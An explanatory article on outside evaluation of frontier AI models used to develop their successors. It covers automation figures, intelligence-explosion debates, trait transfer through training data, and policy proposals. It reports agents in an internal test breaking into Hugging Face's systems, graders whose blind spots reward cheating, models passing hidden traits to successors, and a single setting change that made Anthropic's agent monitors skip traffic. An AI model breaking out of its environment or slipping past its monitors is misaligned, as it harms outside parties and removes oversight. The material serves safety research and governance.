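# Independent external evaluation of frontier AI models used to develop successor models

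## How AI models help build their successors, and how outsiders test models now

In an independent external evaluation of frontier AI models used to develop successor models, organisations separate from an AI company examine the models it uses to build its next ones. They study what those models can do, how they tend to behave, and how the company uses and supervises them. Outside groups have tested new models before release since OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched GPT-4 in 2023. Those tests mostly informed decisions about whether a model was safe to sell to the public. By 2026 developers were also using models to help build the next ones, and had begun to promise that outsiders could examine them more closely. In September of that year executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document which, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test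 if an AI model is safe*, includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The group changes from month to month. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in late 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking. A successor model is a later model that an earlier one helped to build. Internal use means a developer's use of a model in its own research, engineering and operations, whether or not the public can also use the model.

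Automated AI research is AI research and engineering that AI systems do instead of people, in part or in full. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a broader definition. It counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development, and does not cleanly distinguish between helping a researcher and replacing one. An engineer who asks a chatbot for a short function meets this definition but barely meets the narrower one, so a figure for automation can depend on which definition it uses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the existing data, mainly scores on capability tests, may not reflect how much automation happens in practice. It proposes other measures, including the share of AI research spending that goes to capital.

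### Worker, teacher, starting weights

The most visible way AI models help build their successors is by doing work that engineers or researchers would otherwise do. Toner and colleagues divide this work roughly into engineering (coding an experiment, keeping it from crashing, fixing bugs) and science (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting odd results). At the time of their workshop in July 2025, AI seemed most valuable in engineering.

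Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives an example of engineering help. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one environment setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days.

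In April 2026 the company also gave a group of Claude agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) an open research problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of production size.

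Models are weaker at choosing what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone on a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated the suggestion of Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, above the human's choice 64% of the time. That figure overstates the model's ability, because Anthropic had selected moments when the human made a mistake. On 127 other moments, when the human had made a strong move, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

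Models can also help train their successors through reinforcement learning, a common method in which a model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An earlier model can write the tasks and score the attempts. Toner and colleagues report that an employee of a frontier developer was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments (task settings with a way to score attempts) for future models, far more than he could have made alone. They also describe "LLM-as-a-judge", in which a language model makes assessments that once needed a person. Developers now use it on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions to problems.

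Finally, a model can supply the starting weights for its successor. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. A developer can take an existing model's weights and train them further instead of starting from random numbers. OpenAI did this around the launch of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company gave the model further, deliberately adversarial training to find out whether a malicious user could make it highly skilled in areas such as biology or cyberattack. OpenAI made that variant for testing rather than as a product, but a developer does basically the same thing when it builds a new release on an old one's weights.

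One model can fill all these roles, but some are much harder to check than others. A reviewer can read code line by line. A slight bias in a grader is harder to spot, since it shows up only in the behaviour of the model that learned from the grades. A model that starts from an earlier model's weights inherits whatever the earlier training left behind, including anything the developer failed to notice.

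### How far it has gone

Most of the published figures concern the model's role as a worker. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude from its records. Anthropic calls it conservative because the records have gaps and because automatic generators, not people, produced some of the remaining lines.

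Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. It is hard to tell whether this is a ten-point rise since May. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or make clear how much of the code reaches production without people revising it.

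The volume figures have a similar problem. In June, Anthropic said the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. The filing gives a figure of more than 45 times for the average engineer in the three months to the end of September. A few people running very large numbers of agents could raise the average far above the typical engineer's output, so some of the jump from 8 to 45 may come from the change of measure. Anthropic thought even the factor of eight almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

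The filing also reports a figure close to the spending measure that Chan and colleagues propose. Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded the company's monthly personnel costs in April 2026 and grew more than 250-fold between January and September. The comparison is imperfect because customer prices are not Anthropic's own costs and the personnel figure leaves out stock awards.

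None of this shows who decides what work to do, which Anthropic measures separately. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development by this measure. According to Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development, the figure is from August, up from under 1% in February, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Humans still supervise the work that Claude "leads".

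OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Its next goal, an AI researcher by March 2028, is further off than the word "intern" might suggest. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

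All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic warns investors that it calculates several of its operating metrics from internal systems and that no third party has verified them. Infobae notes that the 90% figure comes from those internal records. Anthropic also sells the coding tool whose output it is counting, so one might expect the figures to be biased in its favor.

The one close outside review so far suggests that a company can also understate how much its AI development is accelerating. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also judged that Anthropic's public risk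 report of August had on the whole understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. According to METR, the models could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might come soon.

### From training run to release

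Claude Mythos Preview went through the usual stages in the first half of 2026. During training a developer saves checkpoints, copies of the model as it stands at one point in the run. Once a version is good enough, the developer's own staff begin to use it. Anthropic's charts give Mythos Preview two separate marks, the first for internal access and the second for the released model. In March the company was already asking 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with it. (The median answer was about four times as much as without any AI, which Anthropic thinks somewhat too high.)

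METR tested an early version of the model in the same month, when the company was already using the model internally. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It could establish only that this length was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure.

Outside testing has usually taken place after internal use has begun and shortly before release. Evaluators send tasks through an interface to a model on the developer's machines and collect the answers, while the weights stay with the developer. OpenAI says that it provides early checkpoints and some of its own test results. It says it also provides versions with fewer safeguards where the subject calls for it, so that testers in biology or cybersecurity can see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Several organisations have also seen the model's chain of thought,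 the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their reports before they publish.

External evaluators get little time to test models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit, then received only four business days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

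Some models help build their successors without being publicly released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the acceleration that METR described came from unreleased internal models. METR knew them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and their training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. Tests triggered by a public launch would not yet have covered any of them when METR published in November.

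METR (2025) announced that it would assess the risk at each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and combine the results into an overview of the industry. The first result was its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. For that study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

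### Evaluation, audit and embedded assessment

An evaluation is any measurement or analysis of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well it is safeguarded. The evaluator typically gives the model a set of questions or scenarios and studies the responses. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is one example. Attacking the safeguards themselves also counts as evaluation. In March 2026, for example, METR tried to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, an exercise listed in METR's *Featured Research*.

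An auditor checks a developer's claims about itself against a stated standard, using evidence that the public cannot see. METR (2026) did something close to this in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research. It found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One weak point was a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and thought the results provided little information about the overall level of risk.

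A second review was closer to a true audit because Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and much other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review was limited by its use of Anthropic's own threshold, because checking models against a threshold does not show that it is set in the right place.

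In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer, with access to its systems, staff and documents. Anthropic announced the first such partnership in mid-September 2026 with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own staff. KSL reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, described METR's 11 weeks of work that autumn as separate from the embedded programme, though the two appear similar.

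### The evaluators

Six organisations come up again and again in this field.

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies how far AI agents can work on their own and whether they could escape human control. It lives on donations and takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they meter use.
- Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It published a report on OpenAI's o1 model.
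- Transluce is a nonprofit AI research group. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry body.
- SecureBio concentrates on biology, and above all on whether a model could help someone to cause harm with it.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models for serious risks.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is its American counterpart, within the Department of Commerce.

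OpenAI says it works with both government bodies. Specialist firms, academics and now a large consultancy do similar work, but the field is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted legislation on independent verification, estimates that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Evaluators also depend largely on invitations from developers. According to NPR, no law yet requires a developer to submit to third-party evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators.

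## The argument for outside evaluation, premise by premise

The case for having outsiders evaluate models that help to build their successors has four premises:

1. A developer's internal use of a model can cause serious harm before any release.
2. Faults or hidden aims in a model can pass to its successors.
3. The developer's own assessment is not enough, because the developer has commercial interests and blind spots.
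4. Outsiders with enough access can find what insiders miss, and can change what the developer does.

The conclusion is that independent outsiders should evaluate these models while the developer is using them, without waiting for a launch. This doesn't strictly follow even if all four premises are true, because the drawbacks of outside evaluation might outweigh its benefits, or some other measure might do more good.

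### Harm before release

The most prominent recent account of the danger is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI progress so fast that it compresses years of advances into months or less, because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

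They describe three risks. First, AI capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. Second, people could lose oversight of the research, because as they take less part in it, they get fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. Third, checks on power could weaken. A state with a modest military lead might make it decisive, and anyone with secret access to a frontier model could use it to sway key decision-makers.

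Much of the damage from fast progress would come only after someone deployed the new systems, but loss of oversight could happen without any release. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that internal use can harm people outside the company. It is much less clear how bad the harm could get, and the authors call their own scenarios uncertain. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, which would give society more time. Physical experiments and supply chains would still be slow, and AI could also speed up safety research.

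Toner and colleagues' workshop covered the same ground a year earlier. It brought together people from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half behind closed doors. Toner and colleagues report broad agreement that something like an intelligence explosion is possible and that it warrants preparation now. The participants disagreed widely about how likely it is, and tended to talk past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would go:

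- In an explosion, AI takes over a growing share of the research. A productivity gain of perhaps 20% becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold, and each obstacle soon gives way to the faster pace.
- In a fizzle, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but each improvement buys too little further progress, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- On the Amdahl's law picture, named after a rule in computer science, AI speeds up some tasks (writing code, running experiments) and leaves others alone (inventing research programmes, operating data centres). The slow tasks then set the pace of the whole.
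- On the expanding pie picture, researchers keep finding that progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may be very fast, but people stay central to it.

Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the AI companies. Some found it obvious that a system able to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the real world, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing. If the second group is right, large effects elsewhere would come some time after automation inside the companies, and governments could use that time to respond.

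Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may not decide between the fast and slow views, because each side can explain away contrary evidence. For example, when a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress sees a limit on its general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress sees clumsy software that engineers will soon replace. An outside evaluator who reports that automation has reached some percentage should therefore not expect to settle the argument. The participants still wanted the data, and thought that much better indicators were possible.

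Expert opinion leans towards concern. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of the 25 AI experts in a 2025 survey thought an intelligence explosion could follow if AI took over AI research, and 20 called the danger "severe and urgent". The survey was small, however, and an expert can think an intelligence explosion possible but unlikely.

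### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Whether progress would run away depends on how much a better model speeds up the development of the next one. Chan and colleagues start by estimating the size of the AI workforce. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model working on an AI research task for up to eight hours produces around 500,000 tokens. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though they allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. The figure assumes that models will reach expert level and cost no more to run than today's.

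Adding researchers does not guarantee faster progress, because the easy ideas are found first. Chan and colleagues weigh the benefit of more researchers against the growing difficulty of finding ideas with a number, r, that economists call the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research, the research workforce grows in proportion to the quality of the software. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. They take their values of r from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. At the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

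This result is fragile because in two of the three subfields the 90% range for r extends well below 1, where there is no acceleration. The data also come from years when developers were rapidly adding computing power, which may account for some of the progress that the estimates credit to research. The authors say this would bias r upwards. They also point to omissions that could make r too low, such as improvements that developers make to a model after its main training run. The calculation leaves out other obstacles too, including limits on computing for experiments, shortages of data, tasks that AI cannot do, and training runs that can take three months or more.

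Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is strong enough now. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the developer adds no more staff or computing. In their basic model this happens when

a + (b × c) > 1.

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The first, a, is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of better ones, and the equivalent figure in most industries is well below 1. The second, b, is the effect of more capable models on that discovery, and the third, c, is the effect of better algorithms on the capability of models. The product of b and c is the strength of the loop people mean by AI improving itself. A shortage of human judgement, computing or data could weaken this loop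 at any time.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on gains reported by AI engineers, the figure has been about 9% since coding agents launched. The loop therefore looks too weak at present to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. In a note on METR's website (METR, 2026), two of the researchers call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

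The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists his main reasons: AI can so far automate only short stretches of research, returns to research diminish, further gains will need exponentially more money and computing, and overall progress shows no sign yet of accelerating. As a counterpoint, the essay cites METR's guess that about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic was due to AI. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

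Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is a bit more than halfway to the threshold, while Naam estimates that it is no more than a fifth of the way. They may not be measuring quite the same thing, but a gap that wide suggests that nobody knows the answer well. The 9% rests on productivity gains that people at AI companies have reported about their own work. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies for several unpublished figures, including how each company divides its research spending between people, data and computing.

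If the sceptics are right, much of the worry about progress outrunning society goes away, and watching for an intelligence explosion is no longer urgent. The worry about oversight remains, because agents that break out of a test environment do so with the abilities they already have, and a weak feedback loop doesn't prevent that.

### How a fault could reach the next model

An earlier model can shape its successor through the data it writes, the grades it gives and the code it produces. Data is probably the most familiar route. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck described a loop in which the previous model helps generate training data for the next, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reported. Large companies also routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the output of their biggest ones, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence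 race*. In mathematics and coding, a developer can remove errors by checking the answers and keeping only the correct ones, but this would not remove a habit that leaves the answer correct, such as writing working code with a security weakness.

An earlier model that grades a new model's work can pass on a fault without giving the new model any bad examples. Suppose the earlier model tends to miss a particular kind of cheating. The new model tries many approaches, and those that cheat in this way score well. Training then makes this cheating more common, even if the earlier model would never cheat that way itself.

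Code differs from both because the new model doesn't have to learn anything from the old one. An agent that maintains the training system might break a filter that keeps harmful text out of the data, or switch off a check by mistake. A careful reviewer could catch this, but Toner and colleagues expect heavy automation to leave fewer outputs that people can read, and less time to read them.

The most striking evidence on data comes from *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Cloud, Le and colleagues. They instructed a "teacher", a copy of OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls. They then had it continue lists of numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything else. They trained a "student", another copy without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the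 time afterwards, though those replies contained only numbers.

A more harmful trait passed to the student in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly ill-behaved after training on insecure code, and they also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, while students in the comparison groups did so less than 1% of the time. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning.

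The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. The paper offers a mathematical explanation. If two networks start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. The signal probably lies in tiny statistical patterns that have this effect only on a network with nearly the same weights.

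How far this applies to successor models therefore depends on how the developer builds them. A company that further trains an existing model on text from a sibling meets the condition, and filtering that text for suspicious content would not help much. Training a new model from random weights mostly avoids this hidden transfer, although the model can still pick up any slant visible in the text. The researchers also planted the traits themselves, in models well below the frontier.

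The claim that models could pass on hidden aims is harder to support than the claim that they could pass on faults. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems, meaning those with aims their developers did not intend, could "poison" the development of their successors, but they give no example. Toner and colleagues' report includes among its more speculative concerns the idea that an AI might turn automated research to its own ends, and the possibility that a malicious person might plant such an aim. Outside evaluation would need to catch a flawed grader early whether it had an accidental blind spot or a secret purpose, because by the time of a launch the next model may already have learned from it.

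### Why not leave it to the developer?

Developers know their own systems far better than outside evaluators do, and they have good reason to find faults. OpenAI, for example, said that the Hugging Face break-in had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of them with no known harm. The companies are clearly looking for problems, but there are evidently many to find, and the public cannot tell how well the companies are sorting through them.

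Commercial interest shows most clearly in what companies publish. Toner and colleagues found that public information about automated research is patchy, and gave three reasons: companies have little incentive to spend money collecting it, some of it is commercially sensitive, and a company may choose what it shares to support a story that attracts investors. Commercial interest could also affect how a company responds to bad news. Toner and colleagues expect competition to drive developers to automate as fast as they can, even those who regard the loss of oversight as undesirable. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that this automation will happen almost entirely out of public view. If so, few outsiders would be in a position to object.

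The evidence for blind spots is more direct. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that some cyber incidents during Anthropic's own testing at first went undetected, and that the Hugging Face break-in exposed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports also suggest blind spots, and METR could check the August report's conclusions against non-public data.

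None of this proves bad faith, since an engineer who built a monitoring system will tend to test it against the attacks she had in mind when she built it. The reviews also cover only one developer, which had agreed to let METR look. Companies that let nobody in might have more to hide, but that is a guess.

### What outsiders have managed to find

The best example so far is METR's attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, which Charnock and colleagues count as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks on part of the system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify internal agents' traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.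 An evaluator who only queried the model from outside would have had almost no chance of finding it.

Access was much poorer at OpenAI that summer, when METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or look at infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to give a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also noticed gaps in the transcripts they received and asked for a fuller set. "Enough access" is therefore a demanding condition, and the two visits met it to very different degrees.

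Two short engagements, one of them with a single person, are limited evidence, but they show that an outsider can find something that a well-funded safety team missed. It is less clear that outsiders can change what a developer does. Charnock and colleagues suggest that on-site evaluators could also test whether a repair works, which would help with faults that the developer wants to fix. Getting a developer to stop a profitable project because of a finding would be much harder, and METR has no power to make a developer act on one.

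### Time and trade secrets

Outside review takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff, who have to vet the visitors, set up their machines and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues think that much of this work is like taking on a new employee, and that standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce it. They think the burden on evaluators is greater. Few organisations can do the work, and an evaluator working inside one developer is unavailable for other tests. That seems a more serious problem than the developer's lost hours, because it limits how many companies evaluators can examine at once.

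Trade secrets are the more obvious worry. An evaluator who works on site may overhear conversations, see unrelated projects and learn how the engineers approach problems, and she can't unlearn this, whatever contract she signs. Charnock and colleagues would limit what evaluators can open, log what they do, give them company-owned devices and keep them away from unrelated work. They would also add a cooling-off period like the one in US finance, where certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. AI researchers can often move straight to a competitor, so an evaluator bound by strict rules might be less of a risk than the developer's own staff.

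Outside evaluation also creates a legal risk for developers, because an evaluator's notes may end up in court. A federal judge ordered the bank Capital One, for example, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments stay voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them. Contracts can require an evaluator to warn the developer of a demand for documents and to ask the court for confidential treatment. But Charnock and colleagues accept that some exposure is unavoidable, since a review that could never embarrass the developer would give little assurance.

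### Disclosure, or models open to rivals

An alternative is to have developers disclose more, which takes fewer people than inspection and could cover every developer at once. Toner and colleagues suggest that detailed and sensitive figures could go to the government and general ones to the public, and that legal protection for whistleblowers could reveal what companies leave out. But participants with government experience praised how readily companies already share information informally, and a strict legal duty to disclose might end that by giving company lawyers more say over each answer. It could also fix in law a list of measures that soon goes out of date.

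More importantly, someone still has to check the figures a developer discloses. Disclosure also covers only what the developer knows, so it could not have revealed the setting that hid agents from Anthropic's monitors. Disclosure may work better as a starting point for evaluators than as a replacement for them.

A more radical proposal, called internal model transparency, would require a developer to offer a model to researchers at rival companies as soon as it began using that model internally. The aim is to weaken the incentive to automate research. Suppose that company A has the best coding model and company B has the best data on scientific research. At present, A can use its coding model to build a better science model and overtake B. Under the proposal, B could also use A's coding model, combine it with its own data and stay ahead in science. A would then gain less from racing to automate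 its research, and might spend the money elsewhere. Rivals' safety teams could also test the model, and the rule could extend to independent evaluators. A regulator would have to check only that rivals were getting the same model the developer used internally, without judging whether any model was safe.

That last check may be harder than it sounds, since a developer could hand over a weakened version or charge an absurd price. In the short term the rule would probably speed up AI progress overall by helping slower companies catch up, and with more companies at the frontier, a slowdown would be harder to arrange. Developers would also keep building strong coding models because customers pay for them. Rivals could study how the model behaves, but they would learn little about what permissions it has inside the company, who monitors it or what it has done to the training code. Rivals would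 also profit from making the model look bad. The proposal might do more than evaluation to slow a race, but it would not replace most of the evaluators' work.

### Which premises rest on judgment

The premise that internal use can do harm before release is well supported, because such harm has already happened. Reasonable people can look at the same figures and disagree about whether the harm could be catastrophic, because that depends on a feedback loop whose strength nobody has measured well and on what very capable systems would do with little oversight.

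Experiments support the claim that one model's faults can pass to another, though hidden transmission has a clear limit. The claim that a model might deliberately shape its successor is still a judgment about future systems. There is good evidence that developers miss problems, drawn from the two companies that outsiders have examined most closely. There is rather less evidence that commercial interest distorts developers' private conclusions. Outsiders have shown that they can find the problems developers miss when they have enough access. For now, outsiders mostly have to trust that developers would act on a finding that was expensive to address.

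Charnock and colleagues believe that the benefits of embedded assessment substantially outweigh the risks. This seems right for monitoring and security, since one person needed only three weeks to find several unknown holes in a system that monitors AI agents. It is harder to say whether it holds for the larger aim of warning of an intelligence explosion, because the experts have not agreed on what a warning would look like.

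## What the policy proposals ask for

Nearly everyone who published a proposal on outside evaluation in 2026 wanted evaluators to do more than test a model shortly before launch. They disagreed about what else evaluators should examine and whether a developer should be free to refuse.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), the first and most detailed plan, proposes that auditors examine whole companies using non-public information. Some of the paper's more than 40 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be natural candidates to do the auditing.

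Two developers followed with proposals in June. OpenAI published a blueprint for a US federal law. Eight days later, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by outsiders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reprints OpenAI's blueprint and criticises it clause by clause.

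In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research (roughly, to limit its speed). Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded in August with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. The same month GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published papers by Charnock and colleagues on embedded assessments and by Chan and colleagues on an intelligence explosion.

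| Proposal (2026) | What outsiders evaluate | Who evaluates | When | Access | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, January | The whole company, including its models, hardware and decision-making | Accredited independent auditors | Periodically, after major changes, and through continuous monitoring | Grows with the level of assurance | Mostly, with incentives from procurement and insurance |
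| OpenAI's blueprint, June (reprinted by Khan) | Severe risks of new models; also internal use, security and progress in automated research | CAISI, and private assessors that it certifies | Before release, periodically, and in a yearly audit | The model, plus the developer's own measurements | No, but CAISI cannot block a release |
| Amodei, June | Models above a computing threshold, for four kinds of risk | A government agency, or private evaluators that it authorises | Before release | Technical testing and auditing | No |
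| Fist and colleagues, August | Major research projects, internal use and risk management | CAISI staff, and outside evaluators that CAISI organises | Ongoing | Government staff inside the company | Yes for research figures, no for disclosure of risk management |
| Anthropic's commitment, September | Safety practices, training and deployment | Embedded outside evaluators | Ongoing | Comparable to an employee's | Yes |
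| Charnock and colleagues, September | Monitoring of internal agents, controls on those agents, and model alignment | Embedded independent evaluators | Continuously, with extra investigations after incidents | Comparable to that of staff doing similar work | Yes, for now |
| Chan and colleagues, September | How far and how fast AI research is being automated | Auditors embedded in the company | During research and development | Inside access, plus required reports | No for the reports |

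Most of these proposals could operate side by side. They are not all independent of one another, because four people helped write both the January paper on auditing and the September paper on embedded assessments.

### Model, system and company

The second column of the table mixes models, systems and companies. A model is the trained network. A system is the model plus everything around it when it works, including the tools and passwords it can use, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the closed environment (or "sandbox") that confines it, the monitors that watch it, and often other agents. The company decides which systems to run, who reads the alerts, and what its computers are used for.

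Amodei's June proposal is mainly about models. Charnock and colleagues concentrate on systems, with some attention to the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to focus on the company, and call it an "abstraction error" to judge the whole by one of its parts. They describe several ways to make this mistake. An auditor might examine a well-behaved public product and miss an internal research model with much broader permissions. An engineer might give a system a new tool the week after an auditor has carefully tested it. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may help with it once software has split the request into many small steps. And a company might guard its customer-facing service well but leave its training infrastructure exposed.

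OpenAI's monitoring in July 2026 shows how a model can pass an evaluation even though the company has made a mistake in deploying it. OpenAI has monitors that read its agents' chain of thought and flag bad behaviour. If an outsider had tested one of those monitors, itself an AI model, on a batch of transcripts, it might well have passed, since OpenAI reports that its monitors do better than relying on employees to raise concerns. Coverage also looked good, with less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored by OpenAI's figures. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which agents broke into Hugging Face. The mistake was in deciding where to use the monitors, so testing the monitor itself might not have revealed it. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring rules to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

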